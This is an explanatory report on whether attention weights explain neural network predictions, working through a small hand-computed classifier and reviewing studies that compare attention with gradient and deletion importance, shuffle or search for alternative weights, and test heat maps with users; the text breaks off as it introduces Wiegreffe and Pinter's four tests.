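# Attention weights as explanations of neural network predictions, their limits, and explanation by training examples

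## What attention weights are and what an explanation must do

Attention weights are numbers that a neural network computes while it processes an input, one for each word of a text or each region of an image. They are never negative and add up to 1, and a layer of the network uses them to average a set of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or region. A word with weight 0.6 supplies 60 percent of the average. The weights are easy to display, and since 2014 researchers have shown them as attention maps, which shade the heavily weighted words or regions. Researchers have often presented these maps as the reason for the network's prediction.

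That last step is disputed. The prediction may not have depended much on the shaded word, and quite different weights might have led to the same answer. Some researchers have turned to explaining predictions by training examples instead of words in the input.

### A three-word classifier

Much of the dispute concerns small text classifiers, for instance a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the usual design. An encoder turns each word t into a vector h_t. A scoring function compares h_t with a query vector q and returns a single number, the score s_t. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

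α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The network averages the vectors with these weights, h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t, and an output layer computes the prediction ŷ = σ(θ · h_α). Here θ is a vector of parameters (numbers that training adjusts), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so ŷ can serve as the probability of a positive review.

Take the review "a dull film", with invented numbers small enough to follow by hand. The encoder gives "a" the vector (0, 0.5), "dull" the vector (1, −4) and "film" the vector (2, 0.5). The query is (1, 0) and the score is the dot product of query and word vector, so only the first component counts, and the scores are 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107. Division gives the attention weights:

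- "a": 0.090
- "dull": 0.245
- "film": 0.665

Let θ be (0, 1), so that the output layer uses only the second component of the average. That component is 0.090 × 0.5 + 0.245 × (−4) + 0.665 × 0.5 = −0.601, and σ(−0.601) = 0.354. The network's predicted probability of a positive review is about 35 percent, so it labels the review negative.

An attention map of this prediction would shade "film" most heavily. Most people would have picked "dull".

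This example is simplified: each word's vector doesn't depend on the neighbouring words. Jain and Wallace mostly studied recurrent encoders, which process the text in order and mix information from neighbouring words into each vector. In such a network, the vector at "film" can contain some information from "dull".

### Queries, keys, values and heads

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, uses the same operation many times over. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it for translation. Its input is a matrix X with one row for each token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Three learned matrices convert X into queries, keys and values: Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V. Every token now has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, and the layer computes

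A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

where d is the length of a query or key vector and softmax works on each row separately. The entry A_ij is the attention weight of token j in the new vector for token i. For "a dull film", A has three rows of three weights, and each row sums to 1. The small classifier is the special case of a single query, hence a single row, in which h_t serves as both key and value.

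The names "query", "key" and "value" are a metaphor taken from looking things up. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what a position offers and the value as the information itself. In the arithmetic, a query and a key produce a large score when their dot product is large, and training adjusts the matrices so that the resulting averages help with the task.

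Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. At d = 64, a typical score would be around 8 in size, and since e⁸ is nearly 3,000, softmax would often put almost all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training stalls when this happens, because small changes to the scores hardly change the weights. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the typical score to about 1.

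A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which run this computation in parallel, each with its own three matrices. The layer joins their outputs, mixes them with a further matrix, adds the result to its input vectors, and passes each position through a small feed-forward network before the next layer begins. The base model of 2017 had eight heads per layer and six layers in its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, which makes 48 attention matrices. A sentence of 20 tokens produces 400 weights in each, or 19,200 in the encoder alone, so anyone who shows a single attention map of a transformer has chosen a head and a layer, or some way of pooling them.

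### How the weights came to pass for reasons

Attention was introduced to fix a problem in machine translation. Earlier networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector before producing any output, and they did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) had the network keep a vector for each source word and compute a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

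Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights for four sentences. Where the English "European Economic Area" became the French "zone économique européenne", the large weights followed the reversed word order and paired "zone" with "Area". They wrote that such plots show which source positions the network treated as more important for each output word. Translation offers a standard for judging the weights, since bilingual readers largely agree on which words correspond. But they also noted that each source vector contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around its position. Even in these first attention maps, therefore, a weight on a position was not quite a weight on the word there.

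In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) next applied attention to image captioning. Their network divides a photograph into a 14-by-14 grid and computes 196 weights for every word of the caption. They enlarged and smoothed the weights, laid them over the photograph, and described the result as "an extra layer of interpretability". They supported this by showing that the maps matched human intuition, including in some cases where the caption was wrong and the map suggested how the mistake arose. They did not test whether the caption would change if the network used other regions.

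In medicine the demand for reasons was more pressing. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from the medical codes recorded at a patient's past visits. Their network matched an ordinary recurrent network in accuracy, with an AUC of 0.8705 against 0.8706 (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random one without it). It computes one attention weight α_j per visit and a further vector β_j that scales the components of the visit's vector. They were careful about what this licenses. The weight α alone, they wrote, shows which visit is influential "but not why". To credit a single code k at visit j they used a longer expression:

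contribution = α_j · W(β_j ⊙ e_k) · x_jk

Here e_k is the vector for the code, ⊙ multiplies component by component, W holds the output parameters, and x_jk is 1 if the code appears in the record. The attention weight is one factor among several.

In the three-word review, word t likewise adds α_t(θ · h_t) to the number that enters σ. "Film" adds 0.665 × 0.5 = 0.333 and "dull" adds 0.245 × (−4) = −0.979. So "dull" changes the total about three times as much as "film" does, though its attention weight is only a little more than a third as large.

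Few later authors kept to that caution. Vaswani and colleagues named interpretability as a possible side benefit of the transformer and observed that many attention heads seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, attributes the weights' appeal to their position in the network, where they connect the input to everything downstream and are trained for the task. The weights also require no extra computation, and because they sum to 1, they look like shares of the credit. The practice of reading them as explanations continued after the first critical tests in 2019. In *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) still call each weight "a direct indication" of how important a feature vector is, while *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* describes the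 weights as offering only "some interpretability".

### Faithful and plausible explanations

People can find an attention map convincing even if it misrepresents how the network works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct.

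Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

They argue that human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness. People who could tell how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. An earlier experiment illustrates this, although it had a different purpose. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. For 100 predicted codes, a physician marked which text snippets from four methods adequately explained the code. The snippets with the highest attention weights did so in 46 cases, and those from a plain text-matching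 method in 48.

The text-matching method picks the phrase most similar to the official description of the code, without any access to the network's computation. It had an advantage because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases in which it found no matching phrase, about 12 percent of all document-code pairs. Attention led narrowly, 22 to 20, on snippets that the physician called highly informative. Still, text matching satisfied the physician about as often as attention did, so a good rating is weak evidence that the network used the snippet.

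Measuring whether explanations help people does not show whether those explanations accurately describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights misrepresented what the model relied on.

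Attention weights are part of the model's computation, which seems to make them more likely to be faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg do not accept this as proof. They argue that any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested. They also think perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Six years later, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary with the task and the model.

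Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the network labelled this review negative. A global explanation describes a model's overall behaviour. Bibal and colleagues note that the debate over attention mostly concerns local explanations. The finding that a certain head regularly links verbs to their objects is global, and it can be true even if that head's weights explain individual predictions poorly.

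### Two other ways to score a word

Testing an attention map requires another measure of feature importance, which is how much one part of the input affects the output. Jain and Wallace used two such measures.

Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes when the input at one word changes slightly. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it. In the three-word classifier this amounts to stretching a word's vector by a tiny fraction and recording the change in ŷ per unit of stretch:

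g_t = ŷ(1 − ŷ) · α_t · |θ · h_t|

The factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) is the slope of σ at the current prediction, which is 0.229 here. The result is 0.010 for "a", 0.224 for "dull" and 0.076 for "film". Lengthening the vector of "dull" by 1 percent lowers the probability of a positive review by about 0.002.

A word's leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when that word is removed. Without "dull", softmax divides the weight between "a" and "film", and the probability of a positive review rises from 0.354 to 0.622. Removing "film" instead lowers the probability to 0.058, and removing only "a" lowers it to 0.330.

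| Word | Attention weight | Gradient importance | Leave-one-out importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| dull | 0.245 | 0.224 | 0.268 |
| film | 0.665 | 0.076 | 0.296 |

Leave-one-out and the gradient rank different words first. "Film" scores high on leave-one-out because the remaining attention weights must still sum to 1 after it is removed. Most of its weight goes to "dull", which rises from 0.245 to 0.731. The gradient doesn't reflect this shift because it is computed with the attention weights held fixed. If the weights can change too, the two words have nearly equal gradient importance, 0.414 for "dull" and 0.411 for "film".

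So neither measure can establish whether attention is right or wrong, because each measures something well-defined but different. Heat maps of every kind also assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. This assumption can fail even in a three-word input. Leave-one-out has a further weakness, which Sun points out for removal tests in general. Deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to that text may reveal little about its response to the original.

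The idea of scoring by removal extends well beyond words. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied it to phrases, single components of word vectors and hidden units inside the network. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) gives the formula for one component d over a whole collection of texts E:

I(d) = (1/|E|) Σ_e [S(e, c) − S(e, c, ¬d)] / S(e, c)

S(e, c) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label c for text e, and ¬d means that d is set to zero. The sign of the ratio, which the table above omits, shows whether erasing d hurts the correct prediction (negative) or improves it (positive). For single words of the review, with "negative" as the correct label, the same ratio is −1.23 for erasing "dull" and +0.86 for erasing "film". Averaging the ratio over a collection also turns a local score into a global one.

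### Identifiability

Suppose we know only that two numbers, a and b, add up to 5. They could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 4, or −10 and 15, and hearing the same sum again would not help us tell which. The sum is identifiable, meaning that the observations determine it uniquely, but a and b are individually non-identifiable. A different kind of observation can make them identifiable. If we also know that a − b = 1, then a must be 3 and b must be 2. Restricting the possible values may only narrow the choice. If neither number can be negative, a can still be anything from 0 to 5.

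This happens in the three-word classifier. "A" and "film" have the same second component, 0.5, and the output layer uses only that component, so the prediction depends on the sum of their weights and not on how it is divided between them. Swapping the weights, so that "a" gets 0.665 and "film" gets 0.090, leaves the output at 0.354, although an attention map would now highlight "a" instead of "film". Anyone with access to the network can print the weights it computed, but the output alone does not determine them. This non-identifiability weakens the claim that the network gave this answer because it put its weight on "film".

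The rest of this report covers three questions. The first is whether attention weights track what matters to the output, which tests beginning in 2019 tried to establish. The second is whether different attention weights, or different parameters behind them, could have produced the same predictions. The third is what training examples can explain instead, for instance when a researcher rewrites a prediction as a weighted vote among examples that the network represents as similar.

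## Do high attention weights mark the inputs that matter?

In the three-word review, "film" had the highest attention weight, but "dull" ranked first by gradient. The numbers in that example were invented, so it shows only that such a mismatch can happen. To find out how common such mismatches are in trained networks, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out importance on ten datasets.

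### Attention against gradients and deletions

In seven of the datasets, the model chooses between two labels, for example to classify whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge summary belongs to a patient with diabetes. In two others, it answers questions about a text. In the last, SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

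The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained networks with an "average" encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately and combines words only in the attention-weighted average.

For every test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient importance and by leave-one-out importance. They then used Kendall's τ to compare the attention ranking with each of the other two.

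Kendall's τ looks at every pair of words and counts whether two rankings put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite orders and n words,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and unrelated rankings score around 0. In the three-word review, attention and the gradient both rank "dull" and "film" above "a", but order those two words differently. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Attention and leave-one-out put all three pairs in the same order, so τ = 1.

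The table gives the mean τ for each dataset, with a range where the mean differs between labels or between subtasks.

| Dataset | Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, average encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of whole reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| ADR Tweets | Mentions of drug side effects | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
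| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | Diagnosis from hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | Acute or chronic, from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN | Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI | Questions about short artificial stories | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 |
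| SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The mean correlation (τ) between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 with the average encoder, which does not mix information between words. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.08 means the two rankings order 54 percent of word pairs the same way, compared with 50 percent by chance. A τ of 0.47 corresponds to about 74 percent, and 0.84 to 92 percent.

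Many of the weak correlations are statistically significant, especially in the hospital notes, which average around 2,000 tokens. With so many tokens, even a slight tendency to agree is distinguishable from chance, but the agreement would have to be much stronger for the weights to show which words matter.

### Why mixing words blurs the weights

Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the problem. Attention weights apply to the vectors the encoder produces, but an attention map displays them over the original words. This does little harm with the average encoder, because the vector at "film" is computed from "film" alone. After a BiLSTM, that vector may contain information from every word in the review.

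The effect can be large. Suppose we change the three-word classifier so that the encoder makes the vector at "film" half from "film" and half from "dull", and attention puts all its weight on that vector. The second component, which decides the prediction, is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.75. "Dull" contributes −2 and "film" contributes 0.25, so "dull" has eight times the influence of "film" even though "dull" has an attention weight of zero.

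Part of the average encoder's good score comes from the gradient formula, though. When words don't mix, a word's gradient importance contains its own attention weight as a factor, as in the three-word classifier, so the two are likely to correlate. Leave-one-out has no such built-in link, because the network computes new attention weights after each deletion. With leave-one-out, the average encoder's correlation was still higher than the BiLSTM's, by about 0.375 on average, which suggests that mixing accounts for a good part of the gap.

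Later researchers tried to undo the mixing. Bibal and colleagues describe several training methods that tie each position's vector more closely to its own word, or push the vectors at different positions apart. The methods' developers reported that attention weights became more faithful, as one would expect if mixing had made them less faithful.

### Erasing the top weights

If mixing were the only problem, attention weights might still identify the important *vectors*, even if they misidentified the important words. Serrano and Smith tested this in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They set one attention weight to zero without changing the encoder's vectors, then divided the remaining weights by their sum so that they again added up to 1. Without this division, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. They then checked whether the network's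 decision changed.

In the three-word review, where each word's representation contains no information from the other words, this amounts to leaving a word out. Removing "film", which has the highest weight, leaves the decision negative, but removing "dull" turns it positive.

Serrano and Smith's networks sorted questions by topic (Yahoo Answers) or predicted the star rating of a review (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp). Each task had five or ten possible answers. Some networks used a hierarchical design, which averages word vectors into sentence vectors and then sentence vectors into one document vector. Others had a single attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith always erased weights at the last attention layer.

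Erasing the top attention weight nearly always moved the output probabilities further than erasing a randomly chosen one, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference was often tiny, even where the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. Most decisions stayed the same whichever weight was erased. In the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, this was true for 84 to 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset. On Yahoo Answers, erasing the top sentence changed about 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 2 percent for a random sentence. These networks usually average over ten sentences or fewer, so one might have expected the top sentence to matter more.

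Erasing one sentence reveals little when several sentences each carry enough evidence for the decision. Serrano and Smith therefore kept erasing from the top of a ranking down until the decision changed, reasoning that a good ranking should need few erasures. They compared four rankings: by attention weight, at random, by gradient, and by the product of gradient and attention weight. The gradient is how fast the probability of the chosen label rises as a given attention weight rises. In the three-word review, the gradient is highest for "dull", so the gradient ranking changes the decision after one erasure, while the attention ranking removes "film" first and needs two.

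The attention ranking usually did better than the random ranking but often did worse than the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller decision-changing set than the attention ranking did for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it found the smaller set for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

However, the gradient's advantage lies in choosing sets of items. Across all 24 networks, including eight without an encoder, there were 14 in which attention's first choice changed the decision on its own more often than the gradient's first choice did. Attention may therefore be no worse for finding a single influential item.

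None of the rankings worked well for networks that attend over whole documents word by word. Many decisions changed only after a large share of several hundred words was removed. Serrano and Smith point out that a list of hundreds of words would be a poor explanation even if no shorter one existed.

The encoder also mattered. Decisions changed much sooner when it combined only a few neighbouring words than when it was recurrent, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient, or better. So recurrent encoders seem to spread the evidence over many positions, which makes each position look dispensable. This spreading doesn't explain everything, since the product of gradient and attention still often beat attention alone in networks without an encoder.

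### Problems with the yardstick

Both tests compare attention with another measure of importance, and the choice of that measure is open to objection. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective.

Leave-one-out scores can mislead when evidence is redundant. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, deleting one of them barely changes the prediction, so leave-one-out scores both as unimportant. An attention map that gives both words high weight would correlate poorly with these scores, although it might better describe what the network used.

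Kendall's τ is also sensitive to how unimportant words are ranked. If two methods agree on the two most important words in a 20-word sentence, about the average length in SST, but order the other 18 at random, the top two words take part in 37 of the 190 pairs. Agreements and disagreements among the remaining 153 pairs cancel out on average, so the expected τ is only 37/190 = 0.19, even though the two methods would give the same explanation to someone looking at a heat map.

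Jain and Wallace concede the point but give a reason to think it can't explain their results. Unimportant words should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, yet that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than attention's correlation with either measure. SNLI was the only exception.

This reply assumes that the established importance measures generally agree. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested that assumption with five more recent methods. LIME repeatedly deletes random words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on those two inputs. Grad-SHAP is a variant of Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP is a variant of DeepLIFT. The tests covered a BiLSTM and a small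 transformer, DistilBERT, on two sentiment datasets and three datasets of sentence pairs.

Jain and Wallace's finding held for the BiLSTM on sentiment tasks. The five methods correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.97, while attention correlated with them at only 0.11 to 0.25. Some of that agreement is between closely related methods, but LIME, which uses no gradients, still correlated with the other four at 0.44 to 0.65.

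On DistilBERT the agreement disappeared. Apart from the two pairs of closely related methods, no two of the five methods correlated above 0.29 on any dataset. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, reached at most 0.18. Neely and colleagues summarised the transformer's attention with attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers, and the result correlated with the five methods at 0.05 to 0.27. These correlations are low, but outside the two related pairs, the methods used to judge attention correlated about as weakly with each other.

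They also show a sentence for which almost every method highlights the word "technically", although the average τ is 0.01. They conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. This seems right for transformers. The original finding is harder to dismiss for recurrent sentiment classifiers, because the measures used to judge attention do agree with each other on those models.

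It is less clear what should replace correlation. Neely and colleagues suggest having people check whether explanations match human intuition for a given application, but that would select for plausible explanations without testing whether they are faithful.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets so that they knew in advance which features the network had to use. For example, if a planted word alone determines the label, an accurate network must rely on that word, and a good explanation must highlight it. They found deficiencies in all three kinds of explanation they tested, including attention. This method lets researchers check explanations against a known answer, but it requires an artificial task.

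Another approach, in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), masks the words to which a measure assigns high importance and retrains the network on the masked texts. If the measure is faithful, accuracy should fall more than after random masking. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the network had never seen texts with missing words. But the retrained network is no longer the one whose predictions needed explaining.

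### Larger language models

Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers. Similar tests on language models suggest that attention weights contain information about which inputs matter, but that the raw weights are a poor measure of importance.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) scores each token by its average contribution to later positions, removes tokens according to these scores, and measures the change in perplexity (how badly the model predicts a text). For every model, dataset and removal rate tested, raw attention weights were a worse guide to a token's importance than a score that also accounts for the length and direction of the vectors being averaged.

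*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) trained a small network to predict the effect of deleting a token from a passage of step-by-step reasoning. The network's only input was the average attention that the token received from later tokens, with one number for each head in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. After training on 200 mathematics problems, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the actual likelihoods after deletion on 1,000 new problems. Pearson's correlation is not on the same scale as Kendall's τ. The attention weights contained information about the effect of deletion, but extracting it required a second model that had learned how to weigh the heads, a step that an ordinary attention map does not include.

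If a high weight marks an important token, giving a token more weight should have some effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this with prepositions, articles and punctuation marks. Replacing these tokens could hurt a model's predictions. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing random content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. They then added a constant to the attention scores of all such tokens. The largest constant raised the attention these tokens received by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models showed no effect, the larger Llama possibly got worse, and the gains and losses in OPT roughly cancelled out.

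The study is small, with only two random seeds for each Llama model. It also confirmed the extra attention only over a distance of five tokens, but the missing effects it reports are at 40 to 90 tokens. Still, it fits the view that these tokens matter more because of the information in their vectors than because of how much attention they receive.

### Do the maps help people?

A heat map that highlights what matters to the network might still be of little use to the person looking at it. Akula and Zhu (2022) set out to test this in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. They chose image classification because earlier work had found that heat maps of images correlate with feature importance.

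They divided 180 people with no background in machine learning into nine groups. Everyone saw photographs of birds with a network's predictions. Five groups also saw heat maps, each made by a different method, and three groups saw other kinds of explanation, such as what would have to change in the picture for the network to name a different bird. The ninth group saw no explanation. Participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly.

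The groups with heat maps did not do significantly better than the group with no explanation. Two of the alternatives, one based on concepts such as stripes and one on changes to the image, did significantly better than the heat maps. People rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how understandable or accurate the explanations were.

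The title is broader than this experiment supports. The five heat maps came from LIME, gradients and related methods applied to VGG-16, a convolutional network with no attention layer, so none of them displayed attention weights in the sense used here. The result is evidence against heat maps as a format, and is relevant to attention maps only because they share that format.

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) used real attention weights. Five medical experts each classified 200 research articles by study type, with help from a transformer that was right about 97 percent of the time. The interface highlighted words in the abstract according to the attention weights of the last layer, averaged over its heads. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated the model's stated probability above 4. They rated the highlighted words much lower,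 and the rating depended on the design. For systematic reviews, it averaged 2.58 when the weights appeared as background colour and 1.75 when they appeared as bars under the words. The weights were the same in both designs, so such ratings partly measure graphic design. The study also had only five experts and did not test whether the highlighted words had influenced the model.

### A legal model with an erasure check

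Developers still offer attention weights as explanations, and sometimes test them. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case from its description. They cite the debate over attention but argue that the weights are useful in their model.

The design avoids the mixing problem between sentences because a pretrained encoder turns each sentence into a vector on its own. A weight on a sentence's vector is therefore a weight on that sentence. Each law has three attention heads, whose query vectors come from the law's text. When the model predicts a law, it displays each head's highest-weighted sentence, for a maximum of three. For one prediction under the European Convention's ban on torture, it displayed a sentence in which an officer twisted the applicant's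 arms behind her back and handcuffed her.

To check these explanations, Pawar and colleagues removed the displayed sentences and counted how often the model no longer predicted the law, which they call the necessity factor. They also gave the model only the displayed sentences and counted how often it still predicted the law, which they call the sufficiency factor.

| Dataset | Laws to choose from | Predictions | Necessity | Sufficiency |
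|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian court cases | 100 | 59,087 | 0.430 | 0.709 |
| European Court of Human Rights | 10 | 1,657 | 0.122 | 0.902 |

For the European cases, the model's prediction stayed the same 88 percent of the time without the sentences that supposedly explained it. Pawar and colleagues attribute this to repetition in the long case descriptions, which is plausible, since they average about 72 sentences. If ten sentences describe the ill-treatment, removing three still leaves seven. The high sufficiency fits this explanation.

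If the case descriptions are so repetitive, three sentences picked at random might often be enough to support the prediction too, particularly with only ten laws to choose from. Serrano and Smith erased a random item as well as the top one to make this kind of comparison, but Pawar and colleagues report no such test. Without it, a sufficiency of 0.902 shows that the displayed sentences can support the prediction, but not that attention was better than chance at finding them.

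## Can different attention weights give the same prediction?

In the three-word review, swapping the attention weights of "a" and "film" left the prediction at 0.354. Jain and Wallace looked for cases like this in trained networks. They kept the encoder's vectors fixed, changed the attention weights, and recorded how far the output moved. They argued that if the network would have given the same answer with its weight on quite different words, nobody can conclude that it gave the answer because of the highlighted ones.

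### Shuffling the weights

For each test text, Jain and Wallace randomly reassigned the attention weights among the words 100 times. After each shuffle they measured the change in the prediction by its total variation distance,

TVD(ŷ, ŷ′) = ½ Σ_i |ŷ_i − ŷ′_i|

where ŷ_i and ŷ′_i are the probabilities of answer i before and after. With only two possible answers, this is simply the change in the probability of either one. They then took the median of the 100 changes.

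The three weights of "a dull film" have six possible orders. Swapping the weights on "a" and "film" doesn't change the prediction, so only the weight on "dull" matters. If "dull" gets 0.665, the probability of a positive review falls from 0.354 to 0.076. If it gets 0.090, the probability rises to 0.524, which changes the prediction from negative to positive. The median change over the six orders is 0.170, so this network is quite sensitive to shuffling the weights.

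Trained networks were often much less sensitive to changes in their attention weights. In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, a BiLSTM gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention map highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time". Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. The changes were similarly small for many texts in the other datasets, even some in which a single word held much of the weight.

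### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles can miss the most extreme alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. They measured how far apart two sets of weights α and β are by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σ_t α_t ln(α_t / m_t) + ½ Σ_t β_t ln(β_t / m_t)

where m_t is the average of α_t and β_t. The divergence is 0 for identical weights. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets.

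The aim was to find weights that diverged as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible answers. The search covered several sets of weights at once and favoured sets that also differed from one another.

In the three-word review, we can move all the weight of "film" to "a", which gives weights of 0.755, 0.245 and 0. The prediction doesn't change, and the divergence is 0.38. The search couldn't get near 0.69 here because "dull" has to keep nearly all of its weight.

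For the review of the wasted evening, the search found weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste" and still give a prediction of 0.01. Jain and Wallace comment that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Divergences close to the maximum between the original and alternative weights were common across the datasets, and only somewhat rarer when one word had a very high weight.

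Diabetes was an exception. A few words in a hospital note indicate the disease reliably, and when the network had found such words, shuffling the weights changed its prediction a great deal. For these patients, the search found only alternatives fairly similar to the original weights. As with "dull", the prediction depends on these words keeping their weight. Patients without diabetes had no such evidence in their notes, so the search again found very different weights.

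### Weights that no network computed

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention correlates poorly with other importance measures, but objected to what Jain and Wallace concluded from the alternative weights.

One objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment is that a network computes its attention weights using parameters that are trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead picked new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any network would produce those weights.

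In the three-word classifier, changing the query vector can preserve the prediction for one review but alter it for another. Replacing the original query, (1, 0), with (−1, 0) changes the scores to 0, −1 and −2, which swaps the weights of "a" and "film" exactly and leaves the prediction at 0.354. But the network uses the same query for every review. For the shorter review "dull film", the network with the original query puts a weight of 0.269 on "dull" and predicts 0.330, while with the reversed query it puts 0.731 on "dull" and predicts 0.058.

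*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) similarly objects that nobody would have relied on the alternative weights as an explanation, since the model never produces them. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the alternatives might be unlikely under the network's attention parameters.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation is not wrong just because another one exists. Attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". They find the alternatives unsurprising. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and so 179 weights, which the network reduces to a single number. Pawar and colleagues still used this argument in 2025 to defend the attention weights in their legal model.

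### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

In the slides for a talk about their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter list three conditions that attention should meet to count as a faithful explanation. The network should need attention, the weights should be hard to manipulate, and they should remain useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter check these conditions with four tests on BiLSTMs, using six of Jain and Wallace's two-label datasets.

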